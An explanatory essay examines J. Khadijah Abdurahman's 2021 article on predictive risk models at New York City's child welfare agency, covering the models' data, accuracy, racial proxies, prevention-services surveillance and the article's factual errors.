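# Khadijah Abdurahman's "Calculating the Souls of Black Folk": predictive analytics in New York City's child welfare agency

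## What does the article argue, and what was it responding to?

*Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* is an article by J. Khadijah Abdurahman about predictive analytics in New York City's child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS). The *Columbia Journal of Race and Law Forum* published it as a Comment in July 2021 (volume 11, number 4). ACS investigates reports of child abuse and neglect, oversees foster care, and pays for programmes such as therapy and parent training for families whose children stay at home. Since 2018 it has also used a statistical model to rank open investigations by risk.

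ACS presents prediction as a way of getting help to families early. Abdurahman argues that this help is itself a form of surveillance. A family that enters what ACS calls prevention services also enters monitoring and data collection overseen by the agency that can take its children. A model that selects families for help therefore also selects them for surveillance, and most of them are poor and Black or Brown. Because a fairer or more open model would still do this, Abdurahman wants the system dismantled, along with the data infrastructure beneath it. In place of risk scoring, the article proposes a "Get Out mathematics", a phrase that combines the scholar Katherine McKittrick's call to count differently with the title of Jordan Peele's film. It is more an attitude than a method, and it starts from what official statistics leave out, especially the ways people escape.

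Abdurahman's author note lists "Abolitionist" first, before a fellowship at the AI Now Institute, which was then a research institute at New York University. In this debate, an abolitionist wants to replace the child welfare system with other support for families rather than reform it. A year later, *Birthing Predictions of Premature Death* (Abdurahman, 2022), published in the magazine *Logic*, restated the argument from Abdurahman's experience as a foster parent.

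Abdurahman's 2021 article draws on public records, other scholars' work and the agency's response to a freedom of information request. It does not evaluate the models, which an outsider could hardly have done. The request was made in November 2019, when Lipton (2019), in *Predictive analytics at NYC Administration for Children’s Services*, asked the agency (ACS) for code, data and validation studies under state law. ACS postponed its answer three times, released three partly redacted documents, and withheld the code, saying that disclosure "could endanger the life or safety of any person".

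### How a case moves through ACS

A case begins with a call to the Statewide Central Register, New York State's hotline for suspected abuse and neglect. Anyone can call, and teachers and doctors must call if they suspect maltreatment. Once the hotline accepts a report, ACS has to respond, nearly always with an investigation. Greene, Chahine and Baker (2017) counted 64,851 reports in 2016, which ACS merged into 57,160 investigations. ACS had requested their review, *Assessment of New York City Administration for Children's Services Safety Practice*, from the foundation Casey Family Programs.

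Caseworkers must respond within 24 hours, and by Abdurahman's account the investigation then takes 45 to 60 days. They visit the home, question parents and children, and may check the children's bodies for marks. At the end ACS either "indicates" the report, meaning it found enough evidence to support an allegation, or declares it unfounded. An indicated report is an agency finding, not a criminal verdict. The standard of evidence was low in those years. New York required only "some credible evidence", as Greene and colleagues point out, and about 38 per cent of the 2016 investigations met that standard.

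ACS can then close the case, refer the family to prevention services run by nonprofit organisations under contract, or go to the Family Court. There it can seek an order of supervision while the children stay at home (about 5,500 new cases a year at the time of the Casey review) or ask to place them in foster care. Abdurahman reports that 4 per cent of the more than 84,000 children ACS investigated in 2019 went into foster care.

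The killing of six-year-old Zymere Perkins in September 2016 is central to Abdurahman's history, and his case had gone through several of these stages. According to the *Report on the Child Welfare Case of Zymere Perkins* (2016) by the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), the agency had investigated five earlier reports about him. In June 2015 an anonymous caller said that his mother's boyfriend had hit him at least twenty times at a picnic. Two months later ACS indicated that report for inadequate guardianship, a form of neglect, and offered prevention services, which the mother declined. She accepted them after another report that August, and a hospital's programme worked with the family for ten months. Zymere's school made two more reports in early 2016; ACS indicated one and closed the other as unfounded after 23 days. The prevention case formally closed on 19 September. Zymere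 died a week later, and police charged his mother and her boyfriend.

A predictive risk model adds a number to a file of this kind. Weiner and Chor (2019), in *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services*, describe the method as the use of routinely collected administrative data to identify people at risk of an adverse event, or to inform prevention. Both worked at Chapin Hall, a research centre at the University of Chicago that helped build the ACS models. Analysts choose an event that the agency records, such as a later substantiated allegation. They fit a formula that links this event to the facts on file in old cases with known outcomes, then test it on other old cases they had held back. For a new case, the formula estimates the probability that the agency will later record the event, which may or may not match what happens to the child.

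### The programme's beginnings

In Abdurahman's account, the leadership of ACS passed from a commissioner who feared predictive models to one who wanted them. At a White House event in 2016, the government's chief data scientist, DJ Patil, asked Gladys Carrión, then commissioner, what she thought of predictive analytics. "It scares the hell out of me," Carrión said. She spoke of civil liberties and of "widening the net under the guise that we are going to help them". Carrión resigned at the end of the year, after the killing of Zymere Perkins and the public outcry that followed. Mayor Bill de Blasio replaced her with David Hansell, whom he recruited from the consultancy KPMG. In 2017 Kroll, an investigations firm that the state had selected as an outside monitor, published a report that praised the agency's predictive work.

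This is partly right. Hansell did make data central to his reforms, as The Chronicle of Social Change's *Under David Hansell, New York City's ACS Banks on Role of Data* reported in his first year. But the modelling began under Carrión and only went into use under Hansell. Weiner and Chor write that in 2015–2016 a working group settled which outcomes to predict, and that the first models came in 2016–2017. ACS set up the programme's ethics bodies in 2017–2018 and moved to practical applications from 2018. When Greene and colleagues reported in May 2017, two months after Hansell took over, the agency already had four models in development and planned to start using them that year.

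One of the three documents that ACS released to Lipton also supports this. It is titled "Building Capacity to Use Predictive Analytic Modeling in Child Welfare" and dated 24 May 2016. ACS released it again, this time labelled as a letter, in response to a later request by the journalist Feathers (2021), in *Child welfare predictive analytics systems*.

Carrión voiced her fear in the same week as the letter, although Abdurahman dates the remark to July 2016. The article's footnote leads to a 31 May piece in The Chronicle of Social Change about a foster care hackathon, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) on that event is dated 26 May. (The *Logic* essay has the right month.) The Chronicle's reporter also recorded a remark that Abdurahman leaves out. Carrión worried about stigmatising families and did not think prediction was the Holy Grail, but she said, "I do think it is an effective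 tool," and asked how to mitigate the harm. She seems to have feared a tool that her own agency was building and that she expected to work.

The 2021 article stops short of saying that Hansell began the programme. The *Logic* essay comes closer, saying that he commissioned academics from two New York universities to build a model shortly after taking office in 2017. That is hard to reconcile with a working group dating from 2015. The earlier date undermines the story of a turn under Hansell, but I think the argument can survive if it is about institutions. Carrión presided over the first models despite her misgivings, so having a sympathetic commissioner evidently didn't prevent them.

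The killing did affect the use of the models, but indirectly. ACS blamed the death on its own staff, who had not sought medical examinations or contacted relatives, and on supervisors who let them close cases too soon. None of the fifteen reforms in ACS's report was a predictive model, but one barred prevention providers from closing a case with physical abuse allegations until ACS had held a conference about it. ACS lacked the staff to hold all these conferences on time, so families kept places in prevention services that others needed, and the waiting list grew. Greene and colleagues report that ACS therefore planned to use its models to choose which conferences its staff should attend.

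Abdurahman is also wrong about why Kroll was appointed. The article ties the appointment to the settlement of *Elisa W. v. City of New York*, a 2015 class action over harm to children in foster care, and faults Kroll for ignoring the claims in that suit. But the state ordered ACS to hire a monitor after reviewing the Perkins case, and the Administration for Children's Services' *ACS* (2017), the press release that welcomed Kroll's findings, describes the monitor's remit as the protective and preventive programmes. That remit excluded delays in getting children out of foster care but covered racial disproportion in investigations, so Abdurahman's criticism of Kroll still holds on the second point.

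### Du Bois, Gilmore and the charge of genocide

The title comes from *The Souls of Black Folk*, the 1903 book by the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, which opens with the unasked question he sensed behind white people's small talk, "How does it feel to be a problem?" Abdurahman argues that agencies now ask this question through data and look for the answer inside the household. Their records, Abdurahman writes, have no "column in the ledger for tallying complicity", so they leave out what the police, the city's shelters or ACS itself have done to a family.

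"It is impossible to calculate the souls of Black folk," Abdurahman writes. A modeller could agree and still use risk scores, which aren't meant to measure souls. It is harder to answer the article's charge that actuarial reasoning treats traits that accompany bad outcomes as their cause. Weiner and Chor warn in their slides that prediction is neither causality nor a crystal ball. But if the agency responds to a high score with parent training, it acts as though the parent caused the trouble, whatever its analysts believe about causes.

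Abdurahman takes a definition of racism from the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore's *Golden Gulag* (2007), which defines it as the production and exploitation, by the state or outside the law, of "group-differentiated vulnerability to premature death". This definition doesn't depend on anyone's attitude or on unequal treatment of similar cases. Abdurahman can therefore write that the child welfare system is "not biased, or 'unfair'" but racist, because a system could treat equally risky families alike and still leave one group more exposed to early death.

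Meeting this definition takes a good deal of evidence, however, because the system must produce the vulnerability, not just encounter it. Abdurahman points to separation, the termination of Black parents' rights and abuse in foster care, but doesn't compare death rates in a way that would isolate the agency's part. A Californian study that Greene and colleagues cite found that an earlier report to child protective services, whatever its outcome, was the strongest predictor of a young child's death from injury. An agency can take that finding as a reason to watch such families more closely, while an abolitionist can take it as a sign that contact with the agency failed to protect them.

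The gravest claim comes at the start of the article, and it rests on a number. In 1995, Abdurahman writes, "nearly 50,000 children" went from their families into ACS foster care. The source is a press release, Administration for Children’s Services (2020), which says that nearly 50,000 children were *in* the city's foster care system 25 years earlier and sets this beside fewer than 8,000 at the start of 2020. Both figures count children in care at one time. They include children who had entered years before, and they are not a year's removals. Hansell used the number in the same way in City Limits, for the 1990s. (ACS itself dates only from 1996, so the children of 1995 were in the care of its predecessor.)

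For its 25th anniversary, the Administration for Children's Services (2021) put the number of children in care 25 years earlier at nearly 20,000. That is hard to reconcile with the Independent Budget Office's *Under Pressure*, which gives an annual average of more than 34,350 for fiscal year 2000, when the number was falling. The higher count for the mid-1990s is therefore more credible. Reading that count correctly lowers the implied rate of removal in 1995, but the history is still substantial. Children kept entering and leaving care, so the total who passed through it over the decade must have been larger than the number there on any one day.

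Abdurahman argues that these removals "may" amount to genocide under Article 2(e) of the Genocide Convention of 1948, which covers "forcibly transferring children of the group to another group". Such transfers count as genocide only when the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. Abdurahman says the removals may qualify if a formal review can demonstrate that intent. Later, the article uses the term "cultural genocide" and draws on the legal scholar Kurt Mundorff, who reads the Convention as a protection for cultures. The charge has a precedent involving W. E. B. Du Bois, whose book *The Souls of Black Folk* is echoed in the article's title. In 1951 he was among the leaders who presented *We Charge Genocide*, a petition by the Civil Rights Congress, to the United Nations, which refused to acknowledge receipt.

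An obvious objection is that the article does not show intent. It shows large numbers and wide disparities, but officials could have produced both through prejudice, indifference or a mistaken idea of safety, without aiming to destroy Black New Yorkers as a group. Such evidence can meet Gilmore's definition, which requires only effects, without meeting the Convention's, which requires intent. It is also unclear whether the children were transferred "to another group". A Black child who went to a grandmother or a Black foster family stayed within the group, and Abdurahman gives no figures on where the children of the 1990s went.

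Abdurahman calls for a citizens' tribunal, a public hearing outside the courts, to examine why the city removed so many Black children and how many of them it placed outside their culture. Abdurahman argues that the Family Court cannot do this because it considers the best interests of one child at a time, while the Convention protects a group. A defender of ACS could reply that thousands of separate decisions, each with its own stated reason, are poor evidence of a common purpose. But even without a finding of genocide, the demand for a tribunal implies a criticism of ACS for putting its effort into predicting what families will do when it could have examined what its own system did to an earlier generation of them.

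## What data do the models use, and how do they score families?

Abdurahman's account of the data relies largely on two publications from 2017. One is the report by Kroll, the state's monitor at ACS. The other is *Predictive Analytics for City Agencies* by Ravi Shroff, a New York University data scientist who had helped build one of the models.

Kroll's 31-page report had one section on prediction, which Abdurahman quotes at length. Kroll wrote there that each model used "approximately 170 different data points". The examples are ordinary entries in a case file, such as the number of earlier ACS cases, the ages of parents and children, and the types of allegation. Kroll's monitors also examined 150 investigations and referred 15 to the state, according to Social Justice Solutions' *Corporate Investigator Assesses New York City Child Welfare*.

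These files can go back decades. Under the law in 2021, the state hotline's register kept an indicated report until ten years after the youngest child named in it turned 18. A report about a newborn could stay there for 28 years, by which time that child might be a parent under investigation. The state sealed unfounded reports but kept them for ten years, and a new report in that time could unseal them.

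An unfounded report may affect a family's later score, because the predictors Weiner and Chor list include the total number of past investigations as well as the number that ACS indicated. In The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*, which draws on an internal ACS audit, a mother, Jasmine Mitchell, describes two investigations that ACS closed as unfounded. She blames one on an ex-boyfriend and the other on a disgruntled business partner, and says she is still in the database.

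Abdurahman also objects that Shroff doesn't state whether families consented to the use of their records, and that a family who found out would have no recourse. Governments routinely analyse their own records without asking everyone in them, and excluding people who refused would make the data less representative. But that defence is weaker here than it would be for, say, housing benefit records, because benefit applicants provide information to get something, while ACS opened these files after someone else phoned in a report about the family.

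Shroff's model predicted "repeat reports", meaning another investigation of a child whom ACS already knew. He called 55,000 investigations a year a small data set by the standards of Google or Facebook. Abdurahman takes this as a sign of how much data machine learning needs, while acknowledging that Shroff did not ask for more. Shroff also wrote that ACS would not apply the model to the city's children in general, because a model fitted to one population can give misleading results for another. Where an agency collects data in a strongly biased way, he thought the only option might be to improve its procedures. Abdurahman reads this as groundwork for collecting more data. That seems a little unfair, since better procedures could also mean fewer baseless reports, but his remedy does not address the inequality that produced the records.

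Abdurahman's best point about the data is that official records leave out what institutions do to families. Kroll, for instance, advised ACS to obtain police records, but not records of how often the police hurt Black children. ACS might likewise get data on how families behave in homeless shelters without getting any on the squalor of the shelters. The predictors that ACS has made public have the same gap. They include time spent in foster care, for example, but nothing about how a child fared there. When a family scores high, ACS takes another look at the household, but never at the foster home or the shelter.

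### From case file to ranked list

The model ACS applies to open investigations is different from Shroff's. ACS has used this severe-harm model since May 2018, and the city now lists it as the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol tool.

Weiner and Chor define the model's outcome as at least one substantiated allegation of severe harm to the child within two years of the start of the investigation. For 2021, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* gave the outcome as physical or sexual abuse within 18 months. The period is now 24 months. The Markup describes the score as the chance that a child will be severely injured, which is slightly inaccurate because the model predicts substantiated allegations.

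To build the version that Weiner and Chor presented in 2019, analysts used the files of about 200,000 children in investigations that ended in 2013 or 2014. They had some 200 predictors:

- the number of past investigations, how recent they were, and how long ACS had known the family;
- 13 priority codes, 23 types of allegation and 19 "safety factors";
- scores from an existing risk assessment form;
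- the ages of the child and mother, and the number of siblings in each age band;
- the child's race and gender, and the family's borough and community district.

Several of these are judgements caseworkers had already made, so the model's output partly repeats the opinions of the staff it is supposed to help. The Markup also lists the caretaker's physical and mental health and the length in minutes of calls about a child among the inputs.

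The analysts combined the predictors with a random forest, the method that Shroff's team had also chosen. A random forest is made of decision trees, each of which sorts old cases into small groups by asking questions such as whether there were more than three earlier investigations or whether the child is under two. If 12 per cent of the children in one group later had a substantiated allegation, a new child who lands in that group gets an estimate of 12 per cent. A single tree is unreliable because it picks up chance patterns in its data, so a random forest builds hundreds of them, each on a random sample of cases with a random choice of predictors at each split, and averages their estimates. This often predicts better than a simple formula, but no predictor has a fixed weight, so it is hard to tell a parent why a score was high.

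According to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), ACS now scores every child on day 10 of an investigation, rather than day 7 as in 2019. The investigation takes the score of its highest-scoring child, so a family with five children has five chances of a high score, in addition to any effect the number of siblings has within the model. ACS ranks the open cases, and its quality assurance unit reviews those at the top, about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year.

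The reviewers look for gaps in documentation or practice and raise them with the field office. ACS says that neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. Hiding the scores seems to conceal little, since anyone who knows how ACS selects cases knows that a selected case scored high. ACS also says it uses the model only to decide which cases to review. But after a review, a senior specialist may hold an "action meeting" and tell investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that these can include interviews with relatives, referrals to services and consultations with the agency's Family Court lawyers. ACS hasn't studied how the reviews affect case outcomes. Anjana Samat, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Vice that the tool could put pressure on staff to substantiate an allegation.

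### What counts as harm

A substantiated allegation is a proxy for the harm ACS cares about. For abuse to enter the data, somebody has to report it, the hotline has to accept the report, and an investigator has to find enough evidence. Suppose two children suffer the same injury. One lives in a shelter and sees a caseworker every week, while the other has a private doctor and no contact with any agency. The first is much more likely to appear in the data as harmed, and the second may well appear as safe or not appear at all. A model fitted to such records estimates the combined chance that a child is harmed and that an official notices.

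Caseworkers can also substantiate allegations that are false. Samat pointed out that predicting substantiated allegations assumes the substantiations were largely accurate, although caseworkers have had broad leeway in defining abuse. In the 2013 and 2014 investigations, they also needed only "some credible evidence" to substantiate an allegation.

Shroff's model predicted another report of any kind. To the agency's credit, physical and sexual abuse is a better target because it leaves out neglect, the allegation most easily confused with poverty. But this narrower proxy still depends on who is under observation.

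### How often is a flag right?

Weiner and Chor's slides contain enough numbers to work this out. In their data, 5.7 per cent of children had the outcome. At the threshold they use as an illustration, the model catches half of those children (a true-positive rate of 0.5) and wrongly flags 12 per cent of the others (a false-positive rate of 0.12). For 10,000 children, that gives:

| | Later substantiated allegation | No such allegation | Total |
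|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 285 | 1,132 | 1,417 |
| Not flagged | 285 | 8,298 | 8,583 |
| Total | 570 | 9,430 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,417 flags, 285 are correct, or one in five. The model also misses half of the children who have the outcome. So few flags are correct mainly because the outcome is rare. The model wrongly flags 12 per cent of the children without it, and that group is very large. If a fifth of all children had the outcome, about half the flags would be correct at the same two error rates.

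In practice, ACS selects about 6 per cent of investigations, a smaller share than the roughly 15 per cent of children flagged in the illustration. A stricter cut-off should make a larger share of the flags correct but miss more children. Even so, ACS acknowledges in its internal audit that the predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". Together, the two sources suggest that between a fifth and a half of the selected cases are followed by the predicted outcome, though the sources may describe slightly different versions of the model.

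Whether the model's accuracy is poor depends on the alternative. Picking children at random would be right about one time in eighteen. ACS used to choose cases by criteria such as a child under one year old or a caretaker who had abused drugs and alcohol. The audit found that the model predicted which past cases ended in harm more accurately than those criteria did. ACS also told State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, whose office audited the city's use of AI in 2023, that it had compared the model with experienced caseworkers. According to Vice, ACS said the model identified risk better, produced fewer false positives and was more equitable across racial groups.

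These points favor the model if ACS is going to review 3,000 cases anyway. However, a test against past cases uses the same records that make up the proxy. If investigators overlooked abuse in some families and overstated it in others, the model that best reproduces their findings will score best. An "incorrect" flag is also not always a mistake. Some of those families may have been in danger until a relative or a service stepped in, and the data cannot distinguish them from families who were never in danger.

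### What the retraining changed

The number of predictors has apparently grown, from Kroll's 170 to about 200 in Weiner and Chor's slides and 279 in The Markup's report. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* puts it at over 260 for the severe-harm model and its counterpart in prevention services. This doesn't necessarily mean ACS was collecting more about each family. Analysts often turn one fact into several variables (race alone could become six), so the counts aren't strictly comparable.

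The training cases have changed more clearly. The Markup describes a model trained on cases from 2013 and 2014, as do the slides. The city's March 2025 disclosure, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), instead lists investigations that closed between April 2014 and April 2016. A year later, the city reported that ACS had retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022, with about 815,000 observations for training and 205,000 for testing. ACS gave "data drift" as a reason, meaning that policy and practice no longer matched what the old model had learned. The complaint that ACS scores today's families with a model trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 is therefore out of date.

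ACS began using the model in 2018, so the newer training data include families whom an earlier version had selected for review. Those reviews may have led to more scrutiny and therefore more findings, in which case the new model was trained partly on the effects of the old one. The reviews may also have prevented abuse, which would have trained the new model to treat some dangerous situations as safe. ACS has not measured the reviews' effects, so nobody can say which of these is larger.

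ACS also changed how it tested the model. It had tested the earlier version on investigations from the following year, which resembles real use, but it tested the new one on a fifth of the cases from the same period. The data contain about a million observations over eleven years, so each observation appears to be one child in one investigation, and a child investigated three times would appear three times. ACS states that it kept each family in either the training set or the test set for two of its other models, but it doesn't say this about the new one. If members of the same family appear in both sets, the test will overstate how well the model performs.

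In 2025, ACS also removed all identifying information except the case number, which gives some protection against leaks but still lets the agency identify the family. That year it began scoring cases in CARES, a track it increasingly uses instead of a standard investigation. As far as the public record shows, Shroff's assurance that ACS would not score the general population still holds, but ACS now scores a wider group of families.

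### Race and its proxies

In 2019 the predictors included the child's race. By the time of the Comptroller's audit, ACS had removed some of this information, but the phrase Vice quotes from the audit, "eliminating certain types of racial and ethnic data", does not specify what remained. City & State (2023) reported that the auditors saw evidence that ACS had taken steps against possible bias, although the agency could not produce logs of its bias tests. According to The Markup, the model no longer uses race explicitly.

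The model still used "variables that may act as partial proxies for race (e.g., geography)", according to an internal report obtained by The Markup. These include a family's borough, zoning area and community district. New York is so segregated that one can infer a good deal about residents' race from their address. "My neighborhood alone makes me more likely to be abusive or neglectful?" asked Joyce McMillan, who runs the advocacy group Just Making A Change for Families. The model can give two otherwise identical families different scores because of where they live, although this doesn't imply that a neighborhood causes abuse or neglect.

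Geography is the most obvious proxy for race, but not the only one. According to The Markup, New Yorkers report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, so the number of past investigations also carries information about race. ACS could hardly drop that number, because it is one of the most natural predictors of another allegation. Removing race from a model can even do harm. If people report Black families on weaker grounds, a past report is weaker evidence about a Black family than about a white one, and a model without race cannot directly adjust for that.

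An ACS spokesperson acknowledged that "no predictive tool is entirely free from bias" and said that the agency audits whether the model performs similarly for all racial and ethnic groups. ACS describes the retrained model's inputs only in general terms, as records of past and present child welfare involvement, so it is unclear whether the model still uses the geographic variables.

### Police data and private vendors

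The article warned that ACS would draw in other agencies' data. Kroll had recommended new agreements with agencies such as the police and the New York City Housing Authority so that ACS could build more models, and Abdurahman thought this would probably be part of the response to the shortage of data. In its March 2026 disclosure, however, ACS states that the severe-harm model uses only the agency's own administrative data. The data added in the retraining also came from ACS's files, mostly from more recent years.

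On the public record, this prediction has not come true for the severe-harm model. But ACS's own data includes a lot of information from other institutions. When a police officer or a teacher calls the hotline, their judgement becomes ACS data. Another ACS model, which helps to allocate housing vouchers, predicts whether a family in prevention services will apply for a homeless shelter. ACS says that this model also uses only its own data, but ACS doesn't run the shelters, so to train the model it must have somehow learned which families had applied.

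The second warning concerned outsourcing. In April 2017 ACS agreed, without competitive bidding, to pay $1.4 million for SafeMeasures, a data dashboard from the nonprofit National Council on Crime and Delinquency (now Evident Change). Abdurahman argues that handing "civic decision making" to an outside body, without public comment, moves it away from the procedures that hold a government agency to account. She also doubts the supplier's judgement. In Los Angeles County, a pilot had used SafeMeasures to alert caseworkers to children it predicted would commit an offence. There was too little data to show whether this reduced arrests, but the organisation still suggested that more governments try similar programmes.

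SafeMeasures is a dashboard, separate from the risk models. Kroll described it as a platform for models that ACS and its academic partners had developed. Abdurahman quotes this passage but then writes of "ACS' use of SafeMeasures" as if the dashboard itself predicted maltreatment. Weiner and Chor list the dashboard as an intended application of the repeat-reports model, but not of the severe-harm model. The city names no vendor for the severe-harm model, and The Markup reports that an internal data team built it.

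The charge of outsourcing therefore fits the display of case data much better than the severe-harm model. The model was not entirely internal, though, because ACS had help from researchers at New York University, the City University of New York and Chapin Hall. The agency gave Feathers its agreement with the City University's Hunter College and related papers, but withheld parts of them, citing personal privacy and trade secrets. This resembles the loss of accountability that Abdurahman expected from a software vendor, although the partner here was a public university.

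## Does prediction for prevention extend the surveillance of Black families?

Kroll thought ACS had found a better use for predictive models than other agencies had. Other agencies, Kroll wrote, used them to screen cases and identify children who might need foster care, which raised "difficult questions about the 'false positive' rates". ACS wanted to use them to find high-need families and give them more services. On this view, wrongly flagging a family does little harm, because the family is only offered help it doesn't need.

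Abdurahman replies that the help is itself surveillance. If so, she argues, a wrong flag puts a family under watch for no reason, and the word "prevention" mainly protects ACS from the questions Kroll mentioned. She writes that ACS "predicts which families they will prevent from being torn apart by themselves".

The argument behind this starts with a federal law, the Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018:

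1. The Act lets states spend federal foster-care money on services for children at risk of removal, whatever their parents earn. Previously this money depended on family income, and in some states as few as 38 per cent of children entering foster care qualified.
2. State agencies decide who counts as at risk. Because federal money follows enrolment, they gain by enrolling as many families as they can.
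3. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, typically covers these services already, so what the Act really adds is data collection and prediction.
4. Families that enrol come under monitoring, including the adults.
5. Models that pick out families for services therefore widen the net.

Abdurahman takes the last step partly from the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts. Some agencies offer services to parents they rate as low-risk and reserve more coercive measures for the rest. Roberts argues that this practice can draw in parents agencies would once have left alone, and that monitoring then makes them more likely to lose their children.

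### How wide is the net?

ACS investigated about 84,000 children in 2019, and about 3,400 of them went into foster care. Abdurahman reports that more than 45,000 children were in prevention services that year, roughly thirteen for every child removed.

These numbers are good evidence for the argument. The Act is meant for children at "imminent" risk of removal, and ACS almost certainly wasn't about to remove 45,000 children in a year when it removed 3,400. Unless the services are astonishingly effective, most of these families would have kept their children without them, and ACS would probably have closed their cases. Abdurahman also compares the 45,000 with the number of children in foster care in the late 1990s. That comparison is less fair, because the first figure counts everyone served during a year and the second counts children in care at one time.

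Abdurahman had no breakdown of prevention services by race, and inferred from the neighborhoods with the most enrolments that poor Black and Latino families were over-represented. The racial gap in investigations is better documented. Ashleigh Washington, a doctoral candidate at the City University of New York, writes in Just Tech that nearly half of the city's Black children will go through an investigation by age 18, and that they are six times as likely as white children to face one. Nationally, Black children are 88 per cent more likely than white children to face one, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). New York's gap looks unusually large, though the two ratios may not measure quite the same thing.

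### What the law requires

The Act does not require predictive analytics, although the article's abstract refers to its "legislative mandate" to calculate the souls of Black people. Even the prevention money is optional. Abdurahman's own outline of the law describes it as something that "States Have the Option to Use". A state that takes the money has to assess the risk to each child periodically, but a caseworker can do that with a paper form.

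The body of the article makes a weaker claim, that prediction is central to "memos guiding implementation". The footnote leads to a guide by Chapin Hall, which had helped build the ACS models, and the guide is advice, not a mandate. The dates don't fit a mandate either, because ACS began its modelling in 2015–2016 and, by Washington's account, was using a model in prevention services in 2017, before the Act passed.

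Federal policy has since moved towards what the article described. According to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, a November 2025 executive order urged states to adopt prevention services, which the Act often funds, and technology such as predictive analytics. The federal Administration for Children and Families then held a meeting on the models for 21 state and local agencies. Federal grants for predictive analytics and an issue brief on its opportunities followed in 2026, and the think tank FREOPP cites them in arguing for better use of data. States can still decline, but the federal government now encourages and funds what Abdurahman thought the law already required.

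Abdurahman also writes that agencies have "zero incentive" to classify a family as anything other than at risk. But the federal government only matches what a state spends, so each enrolment still costs the state something. The Act also makes foster-care money the payer of last resort, so a state must first try Medicaid and other sources. If Medicaid already pays for most of the services, a state gains little by enrolling more families. If states do stand to gain a lot, the new money must be buying services that Medicaid doesn't cover. This makes it hard to hold at full strength both the claim about incentives and the claim that the Act adds only data and prediction.

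Abdurahman also doubts that the services work. According to the article, the federal clearinghouse that rates them lists more reviews finding its top-rated programmes ineffective or harmful than studies finding favorable effects. This comparison groups ineffective programmes with harmful ones, which are quite different results. But the objection has some force even if the programmes are only ineffective, because they still take up families' time and intrude on their privacy.

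### What enrolment involves

The argument does not depend on the federal law. ACS was enrolling families before 2018, and whether enrolment amounts to surveillance depends on what happens to families afterwards.

The nonprofits that provide the services must enter each family's details in the state's case system, in ACS's own tracking system and in the SafeMeasures dashboard. Washington studied the parents' side of this through 36 interviews with 13 Black parents and over 1,300 pages of public records. A mother whom Washington calls Kaye said that ACS gave her three options within days of starting its investigation: preventive services, preventive services with court supervision, or the removal of her child. She took the first. ACS calls such services voluntary, but few parents would feel free to refuse on those terms.

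Another mother, Kassy, went to the police three months after giving birth to report that her child's father had assaulted her. An officer called the hotline about her, and that night ACS caseworkers came to her door and told her to undress the baby. ACS eventually declared the case unfounded, as it did Kaye's, but still referred her to prevention services. The argument is about families like these, which ACS kept in its system even though it had not found enough evidence against either mother. Kassy left her parents' group, feared that this would bring new allegations, and threatened to find a lawyer. ACS closed her case soon afterwards. A few of the other parents found parts of the counselling helpful.

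Thirteen parents are too few to show how common such experiences are. ACS could also pressure Kaye without an algorithm, because it had the power to take her child. Washington's more specific evidence about prediction comes from the agency's technical documents. ACS uses its repeat-maltreatment model in prevention services, and at least 70 of the model's data points come from an assessment that caseworkers complete while a family is receiving those services. The assessment covers matters such as mental health and coping. At least 21 more data points concern earlier enrolments in therapy-based services. A parent who accepts help therefore supplies data for later scores, whether that data raises or lowers them. Only two of the thirteen parents knew that ACS used algorithms.

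### The tools inside prevention services

The severe-harm model selects from cases that are already open, so it cannot increase the number of families under investigation. It can make an investigation more intensive, and the extra review may lead to a referral to services. The model now also covers CARES, the alternative to a standard investigation. CARES resembles the kind of programme Roberts criticised.

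The March 2026 disclosure by the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation lists four tools for families in prevention services:

| Tool | First used | What it estimates | How ACS uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider score card | September 2021 | Chance of an indicated investigation within 24 months of the start of services | To compare providers that serve families at similar risk |
| Housing model | April 2023 | Chance that a family will apply for a homeless shelter within 12 months | To help find families for 100 housing vouchers |
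| Service utilization model | January 2025 | Chance of an indicated investigation within 24 months of the end of services | To find low-risk families who have been in services for a long time |
| Family conference model | February 2025 | Chance of an indicated investigation within the next 24 months | To decide which planning conferences get an ACS specialist |

The family conference model comes closest to what Abdurahman feared. ACS scores each child about 100 days into a new service and produces a ranked list every month. Managers use the list to assign specialists to the conferences of high-scoring families, where the specialists reassess risk and may change the services. A high score can therefore bring more of the agency's attention to a family that has agreed to accept help.

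The model also has a problem in that it estimates the chance of another finding against the family rather than the family's need for help. The first version of the tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicted new referrals as well as removals. The county stopped predicting referrals because high scores "could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect", as its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). ACS's outcome is stricter, since an investigator must find evidence for the new report, but it still includes neglect, so the same objection partly applies.

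The score card is harder to fit into the argument. ACS uses the repeat-maltreatment model to score every child on day 10 of a prevention case, then sorts the programmes into four risk groups by their average scores. This keeps a nonprofit from looking worse just because its cases are more difficult. Without an adjustment like this, providers would have a reason to avoid the families in most trouble. ACS is still scoring families to judge its contractors, but the disclosure mentions no extra scrutiny of a family as a result.

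The housing model is stronger evidence against the article's argument. It screens for a material need and can lead to a voucher, which is roughly what critics of the system want when they say that families need resources. A provider assesses the family's housing needs in person before offering a voucher, and ACS has other ways of finding eligible families. But there are only 100 vouchers, compared with 45,000 children in services in 2019. The model also considers only families already in prevention services, so a family must accept surveillance before it can get this support. That falls short of Joyce McMillan's demand, which Abdurahman quotes, for "support not surveillance".

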